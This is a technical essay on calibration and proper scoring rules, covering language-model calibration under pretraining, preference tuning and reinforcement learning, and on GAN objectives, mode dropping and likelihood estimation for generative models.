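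$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x)=v\,] = v$$

for every value $v$ that $f$ produces.

In the town with four kinds of day, it rains on 30% of afternoons. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the forecast never helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% after a cloudy morning and 10% after a clear one. She is also calibrated, and her average log-loss is 0.464 nats a day, compared with 0.611 for the first. A third says 70% after a cloudy morning and 10% after a clear one. He is not calibrated, because it rains on only 60% of the days he puts at 70%, but his log-loss is 0.473, so he is still a much better forecaster than the first.

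Calibration is therefore separate from accuracy, which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, define as closeness to the true probability given the evidence, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. Log-loss charges for both kinds of failure. Write $c(v)$ for how often the event actually happens when the forecast is $v$. The expected log-loss is then

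$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(c(f)\,\|\,f\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H\big(c(f)\big)\big],$$

where each number stands for the distribution of a yes-or-no event. The first term is the cost of miscalibration, which is 0.009 nats for the third forecaster and zero for the other two. The second is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the forecast. It is 0.611 for the forecaster who always says 30% and 0.464 for the two who look at the sky.

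Most experiments measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The forecasts are sorted into bins, usually ten, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. The third forecaster's ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

### Where the usual argument fails

Log-loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when a model predicts the true probabilities, which are calibrated. It therefore seems to follow that training a model to minimize log-loss will make it calibrated, as many people expect.

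The last step can fail because training searches only among the functions the model can represent, and may not find the best of them. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, gives the usual argument for logistic regression, but Błasiok and colleagues give a simple case where that argument is wrong.

Half of the cases in their example have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest log-loss is roughly $1/(1+e^{-1.45x})$. At $x = 0.9$ it gives 79%, when the true probability is 50%. At $x = 1.1$ it gives 83%, when the true probability is 100%. Each output comes from a single value of $x$, so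 errors at different values of $x$ can't cancel, and the model is miscalibrated almost everywhere.

Logistic regression can represent the flat forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but that forecast has a log-loss of 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve. More training or more data wouldn't improve the fitted curve's calibration, because it already has the lowest log-loss of any curve the model can represent.

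### The relabelling test

We can easily improve the fitted curve without looking at $x$ again. Replacing every output below 0.19 with 0, every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and every output above 0.81 with 1 lowers the log-loss from 0.424 to 0.347, which is the best possible. Logistic regression can't make this correction itself, because the result is no longer a logistic curve.

Błasiok and colleagues formalize this observation by proving that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. A relabelling is any function $\kappa$ that replaces every occurrence of an output $v$ with $\kappa(v)$.

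If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction $v$ of the cases where it outputs $v$. By propriety, no other number has a lower expected loss in those cases, and averaging over $v$ shows that no remapping of the outputs lowers the overall expected loss. If the predictor is not calibrated, then by strict propriety, replacing each $v$ with the actual frequency $c(v)$ lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ.

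This condition is much weaker than finding the true probabilities. The forecaster who always says 30% meets it, because she gives only one number and no other number would do better. Decision trees, which sort cases into groups and give each group one number, should also meet it, because changing those numbers gives another tree that training could have chosen.

A neural network can't implement every relabelling, and nobody expects it to be perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only gentle relabellings $v \mapsto v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes by more than its input does. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a relabelling can achieve. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$ over functions $\eta$ of the same gentle kind with values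 between −1 and 1. The theorem is

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

For the left-hand inequality, suppose some $\eta$ gives the value $\beta$. Moving each forecast from $v$ to $v + \beta\eta(v)$, cut off at 0 and 1, changes the expected squared loss by at most $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. Since $\eta^2$ never exceeds one, the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$, so a miscalibrated predictor's squared loss can always be reduced. The forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% has a smooth calibration error of 0.04, and correcting the forecasts lowers the squared loss by 0.004, which is between the bounds of 0.0016 and 0.08.

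The square makes the guarantee rather loose. If we know only that the possible gain is below 0.01, the smooth calibration error could still be 0.1.

For log-loss, a similar theorem holds if the relabelling acts on the logit, $\ln(v/(1-v))$, the number a network computes just before turning it into a probability.

### Why large networks may pass

A deep network can use a few extra layers to represent a smooth adjustment to its predicted probabilities, which logistic regression cannot do. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. Błasiok and colleagues expect that developers of leading models have already made these easy improvements.

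They prove one version of this. Suppose training finds the network with the lowest total of squared loss plus $\lambda$ times some measure of complexity, and a gentle relabelling adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then the gap is at most $\lambda$, since otherwise the relabelled network would have a lower total, and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Nobody has shown that ordinary training solves a problem of this form. They also suggest that the usual training algorithm finds simple relabellings on its own, but they call this speculative.

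Like the proof of propriety, the theorem is about expected loss, not loss on the training examples. That helps explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor estimate of their loss on new pictures. Large language models train on so much text that their training loss nearly equals their expected loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add that language-model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while people who train classifiers monitor the error rate and often continue after the held-out loss starts rising.

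### Calibration over meanings

A language model trains on the log-loss of the next token, so the most we can directly hope for is calibrated next-token probabilities. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter. Much of the early evidence comes from such tests, including the calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. People still cite these plots to show that pretraining gives good calibration and that later tuning damages it, but they are now a historical result about one old model.

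Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token probability is its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. If the model is calibrated, it is right on about 70% of the questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers. This measurement uses only samples, although the model's training used stated probabilities.

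They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and deliberately difficult facts (SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the mathematics questions, after writing out its reasoning (a "chain of thought").

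Nearly all the base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, for both words and sentences. This held even for models below a billion parameters, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated in the same way as the forecaster who always says 30%, though these models did give different confidences to different questions.

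Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that extends the relabelling test to whole texts. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most probable answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its log-loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less probable in those cases. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its log-loss.

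The rest of the argument is less secure. They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned gain, which may be too strong. In the example, the correction would save just 0.023 nats per answer, spread over all its tokens, so training has to be sensitive to very small gains. They also argue that the correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first token, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. Otherwise it can't tell which first tokens to make less probable. They prove that a small circuit could make this adjustment given the model's running confidence in its most probable answer.

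This argument shouldn't apply to chain of thought on difficult problems, because a model usually can't predict its answer until it has worked the problem out. As expected, base models were underconfident on both mathematics sets when they reasoned first, even though they were calibrated when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 chains reached other answers, so its share was well below 100%.

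Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea more directly, by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Across the fifteen combinations of model and answer style, all on one data set, the models were worse calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution less accurately. This supports the explanation, but most of the poorly calibrated cases used chain of thought, and something else about chain of thought could produce the same pattern.

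### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, still with log-loss. Preference tuning trains it on comparisons between answers. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a loss that falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and this loss is not proper for predicting text.

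Nakkiran and colleagues' most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Differences in size or pretraining data can't explain the result because all three share the same base model, but this is only one family of models. In the wider set of evaluations, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated. They were usually overconfident, although with chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K.

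Reinforcement learning departs further from log-loss. The model generates answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. For mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

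This is expected because a reward for correctness is a form of the linear score. After a cloudy morning, a model that has to answer "rain" or "dry" earns the most by always answering "rain", so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep a probability of 0.6 on rain. A model can also earn the maximum reward by spreading its probability over several correct texts, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they state that every optimum puts all the probability on a single text.

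### Paying for an honest confidence

One remedy is to make the model write a confidence next to its answer and to score that number with a proper rule. The written confidence can differ greatly from the share of sampled answers that agree. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, measured both for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA. The ECE was 0.35 for written confidences and 0.11 for agreement among repeated answers.

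*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. The new reward is $a - (q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model writes. Since the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by writing its true chance of being right, $p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

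They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the necessary passages. With the correctness reward alone, accuracy was 63.0% and the ECE was 0.37, about what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained to judge the first model's answers, reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement is therefore available without changing the reward, but this requires running a second large model.

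Log-loss can't simply replace the Brier score here. The model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it can make forecasting easier by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage this and trained models on them. The table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy, medium and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with passages removed. $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event.

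| Reward | Expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Log-loss only | $-H(p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log-loss | $p - H(p)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | $p(2p-1)$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

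A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 under all of these schemes. When the reward combines correctness and log-loss, an honest attempt has an expected reward above 0 only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being correct. With twice the Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. The models lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions, as these thresholds imply, and some ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

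Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough. Tan and colleagues show that boundedness isn't necessary. One of their rewards gives $c$ for a correct answer with confidence $c$, and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. If the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, the expected reward is $p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which still rises with $p$. This reward kept accuracy close to normal on three of the four data sets, but on the easy part of DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy was 33% instead of 53%. The reward has the right optimum there too, so training evidently didn't get close to it.

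Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence, which lets them use log-loss with its extreme values cut off. Ma and colleagues also separate the two, rewarding the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, their model was 4.3% more accurate than one trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues, and its ECE was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training. It is still unsettled whether a combined reward must reduce accuracy, since Damani and colleagues found almost no drop and Tan and colleagues found little with the same formula.

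Tan and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' calibration reward isn't proper, since it uses the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. They are right about single answers, because if an answer is right 60% of the time, reporting 100% confidence minimizes the expected absolute difference. But Ma and colleagues also compare the confidence with the fraction of correct answers in a group of attempts. The best confidence to report is then the median of that fraction, which is close to the true chance of a correct answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score, which it subtracts from the correctness reward, and also draws on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

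### A proper reward with an improper update

Even a strictly proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, generates a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are random.

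They first used an artificial task with 20 categories of question, each with its own chance of a "yes", and rewarded forecasts by log-loss. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed, with an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. They then used experimental results to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

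Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 and all the forecasts in a group are close to it. A slightly higher forecast gains log-score at a rate of 1/0.6 if it rains and loses it at a rate of 1/0.4 if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each happens, the gain and the loss are both 1, so they cancel and the forecast stays where it is. But the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which is proportional to these same rates. The division removes the rates and leaves an upward push of 0.6 against a downward push of 0.4, as the linear score would.

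*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. For these questions, the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spread of scores for each outcome. *AlphaBet* drops the division and only subtracts the average, as Tan and colleagues did.

### Calibrated on which questions?

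Calibration is relative to a distribution of cases. Suppose the town has a cloudier season in which 70% of mornings are overcast, while the chance of rain after each type of morning stays the same. It now rains on 45% of days, so the forecaster who always says 30% is no longer calibrated, but the one who looks at the sky still is. If the chance of rain after an overcast morning also changes, neither forecaster is calibrated.

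Nakkiran and colleagues' theory guarantees calibration only on the distribution a model was trained on, and no model is trained on trivia questions alone. They suppose that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on each question set, provided it can identify the kind of question. They expect this to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in human writing is often wrong.

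Calibration rewards have a similar limit. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset but averaged 0.21 on six other sets of questions. That was still better than the base model's 0.40 and the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness.

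## What adversarial training rewards

GAN training uses log-loss too, but only to score the discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two networks against each other in a game. The discriminator $D$ looks at an outcome $x$ and states the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the data and not from the generator. Training the discriminator raises the following quantity, and training the generator lowers it:

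$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

As before, $q$ is the true distribution, and $p$ is the distribution of the generator's samples. If half of the outcomes are real, the adversarial objective is minus twice the discriminator's average log-loss in predicting whether an outcome is real or generated. The discriminator is therefore a forecaster scored by a strictly proper rule, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator's log-loss as high as possible.

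Suppose a generator for the town prints "cloudy, rain" on 8% of its days instead of 24%. In an even mix of real and generated days, three in four of those days are real, so the best probability to state is 0.75. In general the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x)+p(x)}.$$

Any other strictly proper rule would give the same best answer, and Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list the Brier score as one alternative. With log-loss, putting $D^*$ back into the objective leaves the generator minimizing

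$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(q, p), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(q,p) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m),$$

where $m = (p+q)/2$ is the average of the two distributions. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A discriminator that always says 50% has a log-loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is how much the best discriminator improves on that. It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ both equal their average, which means $p = q$.

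*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that even in this idealized setting the generator does not maximize likelihood. The two objectives still have the same unique optimum, so an ideal GAN matches the data distribution exactly, as does an ideal model trained on log-loss. Any difference between them must come from falling short of the ideal.

Real training falls short of the theory. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every step and that training can adjust $p$ directly. In practice they alternated single steps for each network and adjusted the generator's weights, which their proof doesn't cover. They also recommend a different objective for the generator, maximizing $\log D(G(z))$, because the original objective is almost flat early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects generated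 samples. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, notes that the theorem about the optimum applies only to distributions that have densities, which most generators lack.

### The price of leaving something out

Suppose the town has hail on 5% of days, and a generator never produces hail but gets everything else in the right proportions. As a forecast, the generator's distribution has infinite expected log-loss, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real distribution is only 0.018 nats. The best discriminator assigns a probability of 1 that a day with hail is real, and 0.487 that any other day is. If it must label each day, it labels hail days real and all others generated, and is right 52.5% of the time.

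The opposite mistake is to produce things that never happen. The table compares the two mistakes, and two others, under both objectives.

| Model's error | Extra log-loss (nats) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | Best discriminator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes hail (true probability 5%) | infinite | 0.018 | 52.5% |
| Makes hail a tenth as often as it should | 0.071 | 0.011 | 52.25% |
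| Makes impossible days 5% of the time | 0.051 | 0.018 | 52.5% |
| Makes impossible days 99% of the time | 4.61 | 0.665 | 99.5% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats omissions and inventions of the same size equally, and it can never exceed 0.693. Log-loss penalizes omissions without limit but inventions only lightly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes the argument in the last row about pictures. If 99% of an excellent model's output is replaced with noise, its log-loss rises by at most $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats per picture, while good and bad models of small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over 3,072 colour values, the increase is about 0.002 bits each, too small to notice in a table of results. Log-loss therefore barely detects this noise, which is the fault that a discriminator catches most easily.

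Which fault matters more depends on the use. Theis and colleagues mention compression, which needs adequate probability for every plausible image, and some kinds of image repair, where one plausible result may be enough. They also fitted a single round bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimizing the KL divergence produced a wide curve that covered all the data and the empty space between clusters, while minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence produced a narrow curve that fitted one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data. No single bell curve could match the data, so neither fit is wrong by the measure used to choose it.

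Omissions are probably harder to repair because a generator gets feedback only on outcomes it has made. A generator that never makes hail gets no feedback about hail. In the example, the best discriminator gives 0.487 to every ordinary day, so the generator gains nothing by changing one ordinary day into another. A real discriminator's output varies smoothly between similar pictures, which may push the generator somewhat toward a missing kind of outcome. Goodfellow and colleagues warned from the beginning of the extreme case, in which a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator can collapse, turning too many noise vectors into the same output. Failures of this kind are usually called *mode dropping* or *mode collapse*, where a mode is a peak of the distribution or, more loosely, a kind of outcome.

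### Discriminators of limited size

The figure of 0.018 nats was calculated for a perfect discriminator. With finite data, a perfect discriminator would be useless, because it could memorize the training pictures and reject everything else. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a bell curve and a finite sample from it is always $\ln 2$, the maximum. A perfect generator would therefore get the worst possible score against its own training data. GAN training works only because real discriminators are limited networks.

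But limited networks can't see everything. Arora and colleagues consider all discriminators with $n$ adjustable parameters and prove that, if one draws roughly

$$m \approx \frac{n \log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pictures from the true distribution, none of these discriminators can tell the full distribution from a generator that just repeats those $m$ pictures, except by a margin of $\varepsilon$. For a single discriminator, the average output over $m$ random pictures will almost certainly be close to its average over all pictures, and the chance of a gap above $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with $m\varepsilon^2$. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with $n$. Once $m$ is large enough, the first effect wins, and the gap is small for all of them at once. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

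This result is weaker than it may seem. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives over a billion pictures, ignoring the unspecified constant. Those pictures are a fair sample, so about 5% of a billion days would still have hail. The theorem is about a lack of variety within kinds, not about missing kinds. It also shows only that a poor solution exists, which training may never find.

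A larger set of discriminators can detect more differences between the model and the true distribution, but success on the training data may then not carry over to new data. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), guaranteeing that it does carry over depends on keeping the set small, while guaranteeing that a perfect score identifies the true distribution requires a set rich enough to approximate any bounded continuous function.

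### The birthday test

To find out what actual generators do, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, although there are 365 days. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. So if 400 generated faces usually include a duplicate, the generator probably makes no more than about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ different faces. (The square is a slight overestimate. If all faces are equally likely, a 50% chance of a duplicate at 400 implies about 115,000.)

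Exact duplicates practically never occur, so Arora and Zhang had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and then judged by eye whether any showed the same picture. They first tested generators trained on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. Batches of about 400 images from DCGAN, a standard design of the time, contained a duplicate at least half the time. ALI, which trains an encoder together with the generator, needed batches of 1,000 to reach that rate, which suggests it can produce about a million different faces. On CIFAR-10 they tested the generator with the best sample scores they knew of, one class at a time. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500, but cars and frogs needed only 50. The result for cars suggests that the generator can produce at most 2,500 different ones, although the data set has 6,000 pictures of cars.

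The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so these generators hadn't simply memorized the data. In a rough further experiment with DCGANs, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, which fits Arora and colleagues' theory.

A generator that produces one picture 10% of the time and otherwise has endless variety would fail the test badly. Something like that happened with pictures of bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples had the same noise pattern and the closest clean pairs didn't look alike. Arora and Zhang reply that such uneven output is itself a fault, which is fair, but it means the test measures repetition and doesn't really count possible pictures. They also couldn't apply the test to VAEs, because the samples were too blurry to tell whether two faces were the same. This is a more serious problem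 for any comparison with log-loss, since the results show that some GANs had little variety but not that models trained on likelihood had more.

These counts describe generators from 2016 and 2017. Distilled generators such as FLUX-schnell and SANA-Sprint still use adversarial losses, but they learn from a trained diffusion model, so we can't infer how varied their samples are from the DCGAN figures.

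### Estimating a likelihood afterwards

If a user could recover a generator's log-loss after training, they could detect an omission from it. The traditional way to estimate the log-loss is a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate. One draws many samples, places a small bell curve on each, and treats the average of these curves as the model's density. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for their first GAN. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reported a log-likelihood (the negative of the log-loss, so higher is better) of 225 nats, compared with 214 for the best of three earlier models. They cautioned that the method does poorly in high dimensions.

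Theis and colleagues showed how poorly the estimate performs by applying it to samples from the true distribution, which scored 243. They then used k-means, which sorts the digits into clusters and averages each cluster, and these averages scored 313. This is probably because an average digit lies closer to the members of its cluster than they lie to each other, so a limited number of averages covers the space better than the same number of real digits. The estimate is therefore an improper scoring rule, since a model can score higher than the true distribution. Even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels and a very large number of samples, the estimate stayed far from the correct value.

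Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, found a much better method. They gave each generator a density by adding Gaussian noise to its output, the repair that Goodfellow mentions in his tutorial. A kernel density estimate is then the same as averaging over random draws of $z$, which would take impractically many. Annealed importance sampling approaches the right $z$ gradually. It starts from a random $z$ with a weight of 1 and runs through a series of distributions

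$$f_t(z) = p(z)\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big)^{\beta_t},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the picture $x$ given $z$, and $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At each stage the weight is multiplied by $f_t(z)/f_{t-1}(z)$, and then a few random moves adapt $z$ to the new distribution. Neighbouring distributions are nearly the same, so each factor is easy to estimate. The average final weight over many runs is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, and its logarithm is very unlikely to be much too high. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 stages and 16 runs per picture. To check the errors, they took pictures that the model itself had made, for which they knew a correct $z$, and ran the procedure backwards to get an upper bound. The two bounds were within about 2 nats for five of their six models and 10 nats apart for the larger GAN.

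Wu and colleagues trained the same generator network as a VAE and as a GAN on MNIST. For the larger version, the test log-likelihood was 991 nats for the VAE and 627 for the GAN. Kernel density estimates gave 351 and 300, and also ranked a small VAE above the large one, although the small one was almost 300 nats worse. The researchers also couldn't see any difference in sample quality between a small and a large GAN whose log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats.

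The GAN had nearly the same log-likelihood on training and test digits, so memorization can't explain its low score. It did drop outcomes, since 37 of 100 samples were ones and only one was a two. But giving a digit a tenth of its proper share lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, far less than the gap of 364. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for noise vectors that would reproduce particular digits. The VAEs could reproduce almost all of them, while the GANs failed on some, including digits from the training set. The GANs seem to have mainly omitted particular ways of writing a digit.

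A problem with the comparison is that the VAE was trained with the Gaussian noise as part of the model, while the GAN received it only for the evaluation. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) argues that such noise may be a poor assumption for high-dimensional data and instead proposes a lower bound on the likelihood for one type of GAN. Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and found that allowing other noise shapes would improve all their models considerably but would not close the gap. Annealed importance sampling is still used for newer generators, as in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024).

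### Flow-GAN

A generator with an exact density needs no added noise. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained the same normalizing flow, a network with invertible layers, in three ways: on log-loss, against a discriminator, and on a weighted sum of the two objectives. Their adversarial objective was the Wasserstein version, in which the discriminator gives scores instead of probabilities and training limits how steeply the scores can change. In theory, the generator then minimizes the average distance that probability would have to move to turn its distribution into the true one. This objective, too, has its optimum at the true distribution.

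The CIFAR-10 experiments measured log-loss in bits per colour value and sample quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognizes each picture confidently and the pictures are spread across the classes.

| Training objective | Exact log-loss (lower is better) | Kernel density estimate of the log-loss | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 3.54 | 7.82 | 2.92 |
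| Adversarial | 8.53 | 8.28 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 7.79 | 3.90 |

A colour value has 256 possibilities, so a model that assigns every picture the same probability has a log-loss of exactly 8 bits per colour value. The adversarially trained flow, whose probabilities can be computed exactly, had a worse log-loss than that, although its samples scored nearly twice as well as those of the flow trained on log-loss. Its log-loss mostly rose during training as the samples improved. All three cases used the same network, which was clearly capable of producing better probabilities, so here the poor log-loss does come from the adversarial objective.

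The two aims don't always conflict. On MNIST, the combined objective produced the best log-likelihood (3,343 nats, against 3,335 for log-loss alone and 1,604 for adversarial training) and also the best sample score. The sample scores are somewhat suspect, though, because the Inception Score depends only on the classes the classifier assigns. A generator with a single excellent picture per class could score very high. Grover and colleagues also report that a simple mixture of bell curves beat the GANs on both likelihood and sample quality.

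### Can the discriminator supply the density?

A defender of GANs might reply that the missing probabilities are in the other network. The best discriminator does contain information about densities, since rearranging the formula for $D^*$ gives

$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

But this is the ratio of two unknown densities. If the town's generator is perfect, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every day, and its output doesn't show that a clear, dry day is nine times as common as a clear day with rain. We can learn less from the discriminator as the generator improves. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan run into the same obstacle when they try to train a generator by multiplying its density by an estimated ratio and comparing the product with the data. The resulting objective contains the generator's log-density, which isn't available.

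The ratio becomes useful if one of the densities is known. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier learns to tell data from noise with a known density, and multiplying that density by the ratio gives the density of the data. This produces an explicit model, though, and no longer involves the generator. It also works badly when the data look nothing like the noise. Suppose real pictures are $e^{100}$ times as probable under the data as under the noise. A classifier that gives them a probability of 0.9999 of being real has a log-loss only 0.0001 nats per picture higher than a perfect one, so training does little to correct it, but its implied log-ratio is 9.2 instead of 100. Researchers call this problem the density chasm, and the usual remedy is to insert intermediate distributions, as annealed importance sampling does.

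Many tasks need only an average of log-ratios. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_1) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are two generators, this is the difference between their average log-losses on real data, which is what one would want to know when choosing between them. Amalanshu and colleagues prove limits on how precisely anyone can estimate it from samples. In their most striking result, a confidence interval based on $N$ samples has, with high probability, a width of at least

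$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_1) - 2\log N.$$

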